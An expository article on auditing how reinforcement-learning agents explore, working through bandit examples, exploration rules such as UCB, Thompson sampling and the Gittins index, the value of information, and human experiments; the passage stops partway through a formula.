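# Auditing exploration policies of reinforcement-learning agents

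## What exploration is, and what an audit of it asks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Nobody shows it the right answer, and it can find out what reward an action brings only by taking it, so its own choices determine the data it learns from. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best given what the agent knows. Exploration means taking a different action because the outcome may teach the agent something useful for later. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes how an agent can fail in either direction. If it visits only a small part of its environment, it decides badly because it knows too little, and if it keeps looking into unseen parts, it gives up reward it could have had.

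An audit of exploration is an outside examination of why an agent tries the options it does. The agent may try an option because it expects a good reward, because it is unsure how much reward it will get, because the option is new to it, or by chance. An auditor can find the reason in the code if an engineer wrote the agent's rule by hand, but must infer it from the agent's choices, internal states or training if the rule is in the weights of a trained neural network.

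### One bandit, two options

The simplest setting for the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know and can learn only by choosing them. In the version used here, each option has a fixed chance of winning (reward 1) and otherwise loses (reward 0). *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a website deciding which banner ad to show, where a click is a win. The agent's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each possible next action based on what the agent has observed so far.

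Suppose there are two options, A and B. The agent has tried A four times and won three times. It has never tried B.

An agent that reasons with probabilities holds a belief about each option, that is, a probability distribution over what the option pays on average. For win-or-lose options the convenient distribution is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. When both are 1, every win rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The update is simple: add 1 to α after a win and 1 to β after a loss. The mean and variance are

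$$\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

After three wins and one loss, the belief about A changes from Beta(1,1) to Beta(4,2), with mean 4/6 = 0.667 and variance 8/252 = 0.032. The belief about B is still Beta(1,1), with mean 0.5 and variance 0.083. The mean is the option's expected value, and the spread is the agent's uncertainty about the option. Some studies use the variance as the measure of spread and others use its square root, the standard deviation (0.178 for A and 0.289 for B), so the weights they report for uncertainty are not on the same scale.

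An agent's uncertainty about an option differs from outcome noise, the variation that remains however often the agent samples the option. If A truly wins 75% of the time, a single outcome has variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 on the first try and on the ten-thousandth, but the variance of the agent's belief about A's win rate falls to 0.0005 after 300 wins in 400 tries. The two are easy to confuse, even in careful papers. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* (Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines uncertainty in words as the variance of the rewards an option yields, which is outcome noise, but computes the variance of the Beta belief. The confusion does more harm when it is built into an agent, because an agent rewarded for surprise can keep earning that reward from randomness it already understands, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*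 (2026) demonstrates.

Novelty is how little the agent has encountered an option before, regardless of what it knows about the option's reward. B is both novel and uncertain. The two usually occur together in ordinary life, but an option can be uncertain without being novel. Suppose B's picture has already appeared twenty times in earlier games, and each game set new odds. In the present game the belief about B is still Beta(1,1), so the uncertainty is as high as before, but the picture is familiar. Nussenbaum and colleagues quantify novelty as the variance of a second Beta distribution, whose α is the number of past sightings plus one and whose β is 1. This variance is 0.083 for a picture never seen and 0.002 after twenty sightings.

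Whether B is worth trying depends on the horizon, the number of remaining choices in which the agent could use what it learns. With one choice left, the agent has no reason to try B. With a hundred left, trying B once gives up 0.167 of a win on average, but it may reveal that B is better than A, and the agent could then choose B for the other ninety-nine. In some bandits, one can compute the exact value of such a try.

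Regret measures the reward that an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives the usual formula, for $T$ choices:

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{j(t)},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the true average reward of the best option and $\mu_{j(t)}$ that of the option chosen at step $t$. If A wins 70% of the time and B 90%, an agent that stays with A for a hundred rounds has a regret of 20 wins. The calculation needs the true win rates, so an auditor can do it for a task they built themselves but not from the logs of an agent at work in the world. Nor does regret reveal motive. Two agents can lose the same amount, one because it never looked at B and the other because it wouldn't stop looking at something worse.

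### Four rules for choosing

A greedy policy always takes the option with the highest expected value. Here it takes A, and it will probably never try B. Its estimate of B's mean stays at 0.5 until it tries B, so it switches only if its estimate of A's mean falls below 0.5. If A wins 70% of the time, the chance of that is (0.3/0.7)³, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the agent never learns that B wins 90% of the time. In simulations of a three-option bandit by Russo and colleagues, some greedy runs also got stuck on an inferior option.

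The crudest remedy, epsilon-greedy, is to act greedily most of the time and pick at random otherwise. With $K$ options and a small probability ε of a random pick,

$$P(i)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } i \text{ has the highest estimated mean},\\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses ε = 0.1. In our bandit, this means the agent chooses A 95% of the time and B 5%, regardless of how uncertain it is about either. It would choose B 5% of the time whether B had never been tried or had lost a thousand times in a row.

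Softmax makes the probability of a choice rise smoothly with the option's expected value $m_i$:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* describes how the choice becomes uniform as τ grows and greedy as τ shrinks to zero. At τ = 0.1, our agent picks B 16% of the time. Softmax mostly avoids clearly bad options, unlike epsilon-greedy, but neither rule accounts for uncertainty. An option with a mean of 0.5 has the same 16% chance of being picked whether that mean is based on no tries or a thousand.

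Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add an exploration bonus, an amount on top of an option's value because the agent knows little about it, and then take the highest total:

$$\text{choose the } i \text{ with the largest } m_i + k\,s_i.$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the belief and $k$ is the size of the bonus. B overtakes A once $k$ exceeds about 1.5. The best-known version, UCB1, computes the bonus from counts instead of a belief. The bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln n/n_i}$ for an option tried $n_i$ times in $n$ rounds, so untried options have to go first. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) restates the classic 2002 result by Auer and colleagues that UCB1's expected regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, and that no rule can achieve slower growth.

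Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, draws one plausible win rate $\theta_i$ at random from each belief and takes the option with the highest draw. Each option's chance of selection then equals the probability, given the history, that it is the best one:

$$P(i)=\Pr(\theta_i>\theta_j \text{ for all } j\neq i \mid \text{history}).$$

In our bandit, the agent picks B exactly a third of the time. The draw for B is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that it beats a given draw for A is one minus that draw, which averages 1 − 0.667. Russo and colleagues work through a harder case, in which the first option has won 600 times in 1,000, the second 400 in 1,000 and the third 2 in 5. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy would divide its random tries equally among the options, even though the second is almost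 certainly inferior and the third might be the best.

UCB is a case of directed exploration, which means preferring options because they are more uncertain or more informative. Epsilon-greedy and softmax produce random exploration, in which choice becomes more variable without favouring the more informative option. Amin and colleagues class Thompson sampling as directed, but *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (Dubois, Habicht and colleagues, 2021) treats it as random exploration driven by uncertainty. The second description is better when there are two options, because the total uncertainty in the comparison pushes the agent towards B, whichever option that uncertainty belongs to. An agent that was well informed about B and unsure about A would also pick B more often.

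### The formula an auditor would like to fit

Given a record of choices, the natural hope is to break them down into separate motives and weigh each one:

$$\text{utility} = a\times\text{expected value} + b\times\text{uncertainty} + c\times\text{novelty}.$$

The auditor computes this utility for every option at every choice, passes it through a noisy rule such as softmax, and looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The auditor doesn't need a separate temperature, because doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving it. The ratios b/a and c/a therefore describe what the agent prefers, and the overall size of the weights describes how consistently it acts on those preferences.

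Dubois and colleagues fitted a similar formula to people's choices. Volunteers picked apples from three trees and had either one pick or six. Some trees had already shown a few apples, and one might have shown none. In one family of models, a tree's value was its expected reward, plus a weight times the standard deviation of the belief, plus a fixed bonus if the tree was new. Softmax turned these values into choices, and a small ε allowed for picks that ignored value. People explored more when they had six picks. The additive model was second best at predicting choices held out of the fitting, behind a model that combined Thompson sampling with the novelty bonus and the ε. In Thompson sampling, uncertainty changes how noisy the choice is, which a formula that only adds bonuses to expected reward can't capture. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*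 captures this effect with an extra term, the difference in value divided by total uncertainty.

Someone responsible for an agent would want to know all three weights, for different reasons. A small a means that choices follow estimated reward only loosely, so the agent will sometimes take an option it estimates to be poor. In advertising the result is a lost click, but a robot can end up repeating an unsafe movement, which Amin and colleagues point out as a danger of random exploration.

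The weight b can have either sign. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, argue that uncertainty creates two opposed motives, to learn about the unknown because it may hold new rewards and to avoid it because it may be dangerous. An agent with a negative b will stop trying a good option after one unlucky result, and its owner will never see the loss, because nobody records the rewards that option would have given. A large positive b makes the agent take risks with whatever it understands least.

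The weight c matters most for wasted trials and for how an agent behaves on inputs unlike any it has seen before. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that novel parts of an environment distracted people searching for money, even when exploring those parts could not help. The value of b is not a reliable guide to c, since Nussenbaum and colleagues found that people sought novelty while avoiding uncertainty.

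The weights are hard to infer from behavior because agents with different weights can make the same choices. Uncertainty here is a standard deviation, and novelty is 1 for an untried option and 0 otherwise. An agent with a = 6, b = 3 and c = 1 assigns a utility of 4.53 to A and 4.87 to B, so softmax gives B 58% of choices. An agent with a = 6, b = 12 and c = 0 also picks B 58% of the time. So does an agent with a = 6 and neither bonus if its estimate for an untried option starts at 0.72 instead of 0.5, because the optimistic initial value leads it to try new options. An auditor could not tell these three agents apart by watching them make this choice repeatedly.

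A mechanism is identifiable when the available data can distinguish it from its rivals, and here that requires giving the agents a different choice. If B is a familiar picture with new odds, the first agent's share for B drops to 34%, while the second's stays at 58%.

### Exploration in training and exploration afterwards

So far the agent has had one policy. A trained agent usually has at least two, and they can explore quite differently.

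During training, the learning algorithm often adds exploration by mixing random actions into the agent's behaviour or by giving it extra reward for novel situations. Engineers may later remove this added exploration. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) trained agents on Atari video games using one policy to gather experience, and reported scores from an evaluator that ran the current greedy policy alongside it. In our bandit, a training log might show the agent picking B 5% of the time even though the finished agent never picks it. An auditor who fitted weights to that log would be describing the training algorithm rather than the finished agent.

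Alternatively, the finished policy may explore by itself. For example, an agent can be trained on thousands of two-option bandits with different odds, rewarded for its total winnings in each game, and then given a new bandit with its weights frozen. If training has gone well, it tries both options early and settles on the better one, even without added noise and with only its record of the current game changing in the network. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns over many tasks how to learn a new one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls exploration in the outer training loop "meta-exploration" to distinguish it from exploration within a task. Within a new task, the policy must still balance exploration and exploitation. As *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it may give up reward in its first attempts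 if what it learns raises the total later.

An agent that explores widely during training won't necessarily explore afterwards. *Learning to Explore* (2026) argues that most reinforcement-learning methods for language-model agents widen the search during training but do little to help the trained agent in an unfamiliar state. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested this by giving such agents a separate stage to look around before starting the task. Agents rewarded only for task success during training mostly gained little from the extra stage or did worse with it, while agents whose training had alternated between solving tasks and exploring could use it to gather useful information.

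### What the auditor can see

An auditor may have access to the agent's choices only, to its internal states, or to the process that trained it. These correspond roughly to the black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access described in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data and configuration as part of white-box access, and adds a grey-box level for investigators who have logs of an agent's actions but not its weights. Keeping training separate is useful when auditing exploration, because internal states help show what the policy computes now, while training records help show how it came to do so.

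When an auditor can see only the agent's choices, what they can learn depends largely on whether they can set the task. An auditor who can set it can offer the agent option A, which has won three times in four tries, and option B, which is untried, then change one thing at a time. Even then, a choice probability estimated from a hundred repetitions has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 58% is hard to tell from an even split. An auditor who has only logs must use the situations that happened to arise, and in most of them novelty and uncertainty will have varied together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

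Access to internal states removes some of this work. The auditor can read the probability of choosing B without sampling, and can check whether anything inside the network tracks the variance of the belief as it falls from 0.083 to 0.032. To show that the choice depends on such a signal, the auditor also has to alter the signal and see whether the choice changes.

The training process can settle questions that the other two leave open. The agent with the optimistic starting estimate made the same choice as the others above, but if its engineers wrote the estimate in by hand, an auditor can find it in the code. The evidence is weaker with a neural network, because a novelty bonus in the training code shows that the designers rewarded novelty but doesn't establish what the policy learned to do.

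According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties who examine the leading companies' systems often have only black-box access, granted at the developer's discretion, and access to internals or training data remains highly limited.

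## A bandit whose options are replaced: the exact value of exploring

An auditor needs a baseline to judge how an agent explores, and in a small bandit that baseline can be exact. For an agent that maximizes only reward, one can calculate the value of each try of an unknown option without adding a bonus by hand. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* (Averbeck, 2015) does this for several tasks from psychology and neuroscience, including a bandit in which new options keep replacing old ones. The calculation is a good test of the additive formula because the auditor knows in advance that the agent's only motive is reward and can check whether the formula recovers it.

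### Choices that change beliefs

Averbeck describes the bandit as a Markov decision process, in which each action brings some reward and leads to a new state with certain probabilities. The agent cannot see the options' win rates, so the state is its belief about them, and the problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). For win-or-lose options, the belief about each option depends only on how many times the agent has chosen it and how many times it has won. An untried option has belief Beta(1,1). Choosing it leads half the time to a win, which changes the belief to Beta(2,1), and half the time to a loss, which changes it to Beta(1,2).

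The value of choosing option $a$ when the agent's beliefs are $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a)=\underbrace{r(s,a)}_{\text{immediate}}+\underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')}_{\text{future}},\qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The immediate expected value is the mean of the belief about the option. The future expected value is what the agent expects to earn from the next choice onwards if it always chooses as well as possible, averaged over the outcomes it might see now. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

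An uncertain option can have the highest total value even though the formula includes no bonus for uncertainty, because the agent chooses again after seeing the result and can stay with the option if the result is good or leave it if the result is bad. Averbeck accordingly defines an exploratory choice as the choice of an option with a lower immediate value but a higher total value.

In the formula, the value of each choice depends on the value of the next. If the number of choices is fixed, the agent can compute these values by backward induction, starting with the last choice. No choices follow it, so its value is just the mean of the option chosen. Once the agent knows the value of every possible last choice, it can work out the value of the second-to-last choice, and so on back to the present.

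### An example worked backwards

Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with known probability $p$, and the other is untried, with a Beta(1,1) belief about its reward probability. Let $p = 0.6$, with two choices left and no discounting.

If the agent takes the known option first, it expects 0.6 and learns nothing, so it takes the known option again, for an expected total of 1.2. If it takes the untried option first, it expects 0.5 now. After a win, the mean of its belief rises to 0.667, so it chooses that option again. After a loss, the mean falls to 0.333, so it goes back to the known option. The future value is therefore ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.633, and the expected total is 1.133. Exploring raises the future value by 0.033 but lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.1, so the agent should not explore.

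If only the known option changes and two choices are left, the untried option's advantage in future value is ½ × (0.667 − $p$) for $p$ between 0.5 and 0.667. The advantage is 0.083 when $p$ = 0.5 and 0.033 when $p$ = 0.6. It is exactly 0 when $p$ = 0.7, because the untried option would look worse than the known one even after a win, so the agent would go back to the known option whatever happened. The belief about the untried option is the same in all three cases, with a standard deviation of 0.289.

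The value of exploring also depends on the number of choices left. Suppose $p$ is again 0.6, but the agent has three choices left. If it tries the new option and wins, it has two choices left and a belief with mean 0.667. Its best plan is to choose the new option again, then stay with it after a second win (mean 0.75) or return to the known option after a loss. That plan is worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 1.367. If the first try loses, the agent takes the known option twice, for 1.2. Exploring first is therefore worth 0.5 + ½ × 1.367 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783, still slightly less than the 1.800 from taking the known option throughout.

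With four choices left, the order reverses. A win on the first try now leaves three choices worth 2.067, and a loss leaves three worth 1.8. Exploring first is worth 0.5 + ½ × 2.067 + ½ × 1.8 = 2.433, against 2.400 for the known option. The same calculation for the other cases gives the untried option's advantage in future value:

| Known option pays with probability | Immediate value given up by exploring | Advantage, 2 choices left | 3 left | 4 left |
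|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

The agent should explore wherever the advantage exceeds the immediate value given up. This holds throughout the top row, in the middle row only when four choices are left, and nowhere in the bottom row.

In the last column, the advantage of exploring is larger at $p$ = 0.6 than at $p$ = 0.5, although one would expect a better alternative to make exploring less valuable. This happens because an agent that doesn't explore now at $p$ = 0.6 will have three choices left next time, when exploring will no longer be worthwhile, so it will never learn how good the new option is. At $p$ = 0.5 it will try the new option at the next choice anyway, so it loses only a little by waiting.

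### Why a fixed weight on uncertainty fails

A UCB rule with a fixed weight $k$ adds $k$ times the standard deviation to the mean. To match the advantages with two choices left, $k$ would have to be 0.289 when the known option pays 0.5, 0.115 when it pays 0.6 and 0 when it pays 0.7. The unknown option's standard deviation is the same in all three cases, so no single $k$ can match all three advantages.

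The UCB rule also can't match the optimal agent's choices with a single weight $k$, even if its values are allowed to be wrong. At $p$ = 0.6 the rule explores when 0.5 + 0.289$k$ > 0.6, or $k$ > 0.346. The optimal agent explores with four choices left but not with three, so $k$ would have to be above 0.346 in the first case and below it in the second. An auditor who fitted one weight to whole games would get a value somewhere in between. Fitting each round separately would show the agent's apparent taste for uncertainty fading as the game went on, although its goal stayed the same.

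Averbeck found the same effect in longer games. He tracked the values of two options over a game of 50 choices. One option won three times and then lost once, the same record as option A in the previous section's two-option bandit, and the other was untried, like B. At that point the untried option had the higher total value. The gap between the two options' future values also grew with the length of the game.

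Averbeck argues that exploring has value because the unknown option may be better, enough choices remain to benefit if it is, and the agent can switch back if it isn't. In his rough example, 100 choices remain, a known option pays 70% of the time, and an unknown option is equally likely to pay 80% or 20% of the time. An agent that tries the unknown option ten times and then keeps the better one earns 80 in the good case and 65 in the bad one, or 72.5 on average, compared with 70 for never trying it. If the agent could not switch back, the average would be only 50. A bonus based only on the unknown option's uncertainty leaves out both the 70% option the agent can return to and the number of choices that remain.

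### Scoring each option by itself

The exact calculation gets large quickly, because the agent has to consider every combination of beliefs about every option. Some bandits have a simpler method, which gives each option a score, called the Gittins index, that depends on that option alone. The best policy is then to take the option with the highest score. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) credits the discovery to Gittins and Jones in 1974.

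Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the idea as replacing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In the example above, the equivalent option is a known option with a payoff that makes the agent indifferent between the two. For a Beta(1,1) option, that payoff is 0.5 with one choice left, 0.556 with two, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four. A known option that pays 0.6 falls between the last two values, so the agent explores with four choices left but not with three. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) defines this payoff, the finite-horizon Gittins index, in terms of the agent's belief about an option and the number of choices left.

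The original index is for a game that never ends, in which each reward counts γ times as much as the one before. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) gives it as

$$\nu(s)=\sup_{\tau}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t R_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]},$$

where $s$ is the state of one option, $R_t$ its reward at step $t$, and τ a rule for when to give up on it, which can depend on the results so far. The fraction is the average reward per unit of discounted time, and the index is the highest average that any rule for giving up can achieve. The rule matters because it lets the agent keep playing after good results and stop after bad ones, so an uncertain option can score well above its mean.

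Scully and Terenin use a puzzle about boxes to show why looking just one step ahead isn't enough. A player holds a prize of 10. One closed box contains 14 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing, and another contains 18 with probability ⅕ and otherwise nothing. Opening a box costs 1, and the player can keep only one prize. If the player could open just one box, the first would be better, since it adds 1 on average after the cost and the second adds 0.6. But the player can open both, so it is better to start with the second, which gives 11.4 on average against 11.3. Opening the box with the higher index first gives this order directly. A box's index is the sure prize at which the average gain from opening the box equals the cost, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second.

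The shortcut works only if the game goes on forever, rewards are discounted at a constant rate, and an option stays the same while the agent chooses others. A fixed end violates the first condition and, in a sense, the last. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* points out that the number of choices left then becomes part of every option's state, so every option changes at every step, whether or not the agent chooses it.

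The finite-horizon index does give the best choice when the agent has only two options and knows one of them exactly, as in the example with $p$. When both options are uncertain, the index can give the wrong choice. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives a case with two choices to make and normally distributed rewards. The belief about one option has mean 0 and variance 1, and the belief about the other has variance ½. The index favours the second option once its believed mean is above 0.082, but the best policy chooses it only above 0.116. The error is usually small. In Lattimore's simulations with two options and 2,000 choices, the index policy and the optimal policy behaved similarly.

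The index partly matches the additive formula. For normally distributed rewards, Lattimore shows that the index is exactly the mean plus a bonus that depends only on the variance of the belief and the number of choices left. The bonus is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln\beta}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and β grows almost in proportion to the number of choices left when that number is large. This bonus shrinks towards zero near the end of the game, whereas the UCB bonus of an option keeps growing while the agent does not choose it.

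With win-or-lose rewards, the bonus depends on the mean as well. With two choices left it works out as

$$\text{index}-\text{mean}=\frac{\text{variance}}{1+\text{mean}}.$$

For an untried option this is 0.083/1.5 = 0.056. For an option that has won its only try it is 0.056/1.667 = 0.033. The weight on the variance therefore differs, at 0.67 for the first option and 0.6 for the second, even with the horizon fixed and nothing known about the alternatives.

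The index also ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another. With four choices left, the untried option's index is 0.116 above that of a known option that yields 0.5 and 0.016 above that of one that yields 0.6. The true differences in total value are 0.092 and 0.033. This wouldn't matter for an agent that always took the best option, but a softmax rule turns differences in value into probabilities. An auditor who fitted one to the index would predict too strong a preference for exploring over the 0.5 option and too weak a preference for exploring over the 0.6 option.

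### New options for old

Averbeck next analysed a task in which the agent chooses among three options, each with its own chance of winning. On each trial there is a 5% chance that a new option replaces one of the three, so an option lasts 60 trials on average. The agent sees when an option is replaced but doesn't know the new one's chance of winning. Researchers have used versions of the task with people and monkeys, and have since fitted short programs to the monkeys' choices.

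The state consists of six counts, the tries and wins of each option. Each state can lead to 21 others, depending on which option the agent chooses, whether it wins and which option, if any, is replaced. There were too many possible states for Averbeck to solve the problem exactly over long horizons, so he fitted smooth curves to the values. His numbers for this task are therefore close approximations to the optimum. The Gittins theorem doesn't apply, because an option can be replaced while the agent is choosing another.

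When a new option arrives, the agent's belief about it resets to Beta(1,1), and its future value rises relative to that of the other two options. The rise is larger when γ is close to 1, because later rewards then count for more. It is smaller when replacements are more frequent, because a good new option is likely to disappear sooner.

This rise doesn't depend on whether the picture is novel, although Averbeck sometimes calls it a novelty bonus. The state includes only tries and wins since the option arrived, so a familiar picture with new odds has exactly the same value as a picture nobody has ever seen. An agent that preferred the unseen picture would be using something other than the exact value of exploring.

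The task as usually run can't reveal such a preference, because every new picture is both unfamiliar and uncertain when it arrives and loses both properties as the player samples it. An agent that simply prefers new pictures would make much the same early choices as one that calculates their future value. Changing the length of the game would help to tell them apart, because the future value of a new picture depends on the horizon, while a simple preference for new pictures need not.

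### How closely people follow the exact solution

In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) gave 28 adults a version of this task while recording their brains' magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography). The options were three photographs, each with a win rate of 20%, 50% or 80%. Every 5 to 12 trials, a new photograph replaced one of them.

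They computed each option's immediate value (IEV) and future value (FEV) with Averbeck's model and defined the exploration bonus as

$$\text{BONUS}_i=\text{FEV}_i-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\text{FEV}_j.$$

Subtracting the average lowers all three values by the same amount, so it doesn't change which option is best. But it makes each option's bonus depend explicitly on the alternatives. A familiar photograph's bonus drops when a new photograph appears beside it, even though the familiar one hasn't changed.

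Yadav and colleagues counted a choice as exploratory if its bonus was positive and as exploitative if it was negative. This is looser than Averbeck's definition, which also requires a lower immediate value. Suppose an agent has two choices left and can pick either an untried option or one known to give a reward only 40% of the time. The untried option has higher immediate and future value, so even a greedy agent would take it, but its positive bonus would still make the choice exploratory. Yadav and colleagues describe the exploratory choices in their data as having relatively low expected value, but a positive bonus alone doesn't guarantee this.

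By this measure, 58% of choices were exploratory just after a new photograph appeared, falling to 31% by the time the next one was due. The correlation between the model's values and participants' choices was above 0.5. An earlier study of 53 people, *Electrophysiological Markers of Aberrant Cue-Specific Exploration in Hazardous Drinkers* (Campbell, Singh and colleagues, 2023), found an average correlation of 0.737 with the same kind of model, though it varied considerably between people.

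These figures show that the model captures a good part of what people do, but not that people choose optimally. In both studies, the model allowed each participant to weigh the immediate value and the bonus differently, whereas an optimal agent would weigh them equally. The result is again an additive formula, but with a bonus that already takes the alternatives and the horizon into account. A good fit also doesn't mean that people carry out the calculation, and Campbell and colleagues explicitly doubt that participants simulate every possible sequence of choices.

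Their results also suggest that the fitted weight on the bonus can reflect motives other than future value. Half of the pictures in their task showed alcoholic drinks and half showed other drinks. The odds did not depend on the type of drink, so the subject of a picture makes no difference in the exact solution. Yet hazardous drinkers had a higher weight on the bonus for alcohol pictures than the control group did. Campbell and colleagues interpret this to mean that hazardous drinkers valued the future rewards of uncertain alcohol pictures more. It could also reflect attraction to the pictures, which the hazardous drinkers rated as more pleasant. A new alcohol picture has a high bonus because it is new, so a participant who chooses it for its subject will seem to be choosing it for its future value.

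The brain recordings don't settle what the weight means. Yadav and colleagues trained a classifier to use brain activity to tell exploratory choices from exploitative ones, but it scored only about 0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's output was related to both the immediate value and the bonus from about 100 to 150 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. But new pictures also have high bonuses in this task, so a brain response to unfamiliarity alone would also be related to the bonus.

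### Identifying exploration by the value of information

*On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* proposes a way to identify information-seeking actions in any task of this kind. The method calculates each action's value twice, first assuming that the agent will keep observing results and learning from them, then assuming that it must plan without any further observations. The difference is the value of information. This measure builds on Ronald Howard's 1966 idea of measuring information by how much a decision-maker would pay for it.

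In the four-choice example with $p$ = 0.6, the untried option is worth 2.433 to an agent that can learn. An agent that could not learn would expect 0.5 from the first choice and then 0.6 from each of the other three, for a total of 2.3. The difference, 0.133, is the value of information. For the known option, both calculations give 2.4, so the value of information is zero. The measure correctly identifies the untried option as the exploratory choice.

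The proposal's tests use three small grid worlds. In the first, the agent receives noisy readings of its position as it walks to a goal, and every direction has about the same value of information. In the second, the goal is in one of three corners, and the agent can find out which only by going there, so the same moves explore and exploit. The third is a maze with two possible goals near the start and a signal in the opposite direction that reveals which goal is real. The agent begins by walking away from both goals. Its best two moves have the same value without information, so only the value of information explains its choice.

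A weakness of the measure is that it credits an action with everything the agent might learn later, even if the agent learns nothing from the action itself. In the maze, a move that doesn't approach the signal therefore has a value of information of 4.1, compared with 4.5 for the move towards it. In the bandit, with $p$ = 0.5 and three choices left, taking the known option has a value of information of 0.083, although the agent already knows its reward. All of that value comes from trying the other option at the next choice.

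In a bandit, comparing the options' values of information fixes the problem. In the same case, the untried option's value of information is 0.167, which is 0.083 more than the other option's. That difference is exactly the untried option's advantage in future value in the table above, because an agent that never learned anything would have the same prospects after either choice, so those prospects cancel out. In a maze they don't cancel, because a move changes where the agent is as well as what it knows.

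Another approach is to measure how much an agent learns and add this to its reward. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, studied this approach in active inference, a theory of behaviour in which agents value expected information as well as preferred outcomes. Wei proved that, under certain assumptions, adding an information term narrows but doesn't close the worst-case gap between an agent that plans without future observations and the optimal agent. If the rewards are too small compared with the information term, the agent can be distracted into collecting information it doesn't need.

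The bandit shows why. Trying a Beta(1,1) option once provides 0.193 nats of information on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits), whatever the other option yields. With two choices left, that information is worth 0.083 if the known option yields 0.5 and nothing if it yields 0.7. Wei's guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that each observation provides at least 2 nats, and a single win or loss can provide at most 0.693.

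Calculating the value of information requires the agent's beliefs, the rewards it pursues and the number of choices it expects to have. The auditor can supply all three for an agent built to Averbeck's specification. But recurrent neural networks can learn to explore almost optimally without anyone writing these quantities into them, so the auditor would have to assume them or find them inside the network. Even with the right numbers, the result is an action's value to an ideal agent with those beliefs. If an epsilon-greedy agent picks the untried option by chance with four choices left, that choice still has a value of information of 0.133.

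## Two laboratory bandits that separate directed from random exploration

Neither an experimenter studying people nor an auditor of a neural network can look up the beliefs behind a choice. Psychologists have therefore designed bandits in which directed and random exploration affect behaviour differently. Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, distinguished two such effects. An uncertainty bonus biases choices towards one option, whereas sampling from beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, changes how sharply choices respond to a difference in value.

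### Safe and risky options

A later task by Gershman varies the uncertainty behind each trace separately. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, scanned the brains of 31 adults as they performed it. Each played 32 games of ten choices between two slot machines, whose average payoffs were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100. A machine marked S, for safe, paid the same amount throughout a game. A machine marked R, for risky, paid amounts that varied around its average with a variance of 16. The players knew how the machines worked and had been told that the letters did not indicate how good a machine was.

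The letters do determine how fast a player can learn. Let $Q$ be the mean of the player's belief about a machine's average payoff and σ the standard deviation of that belief. Every machine starts at $Q$ = 0 and σ = 10. After a payoff $r$, an ideal learner updates the belief by

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q),\qquad \sigma^2\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\sigma^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2},$$

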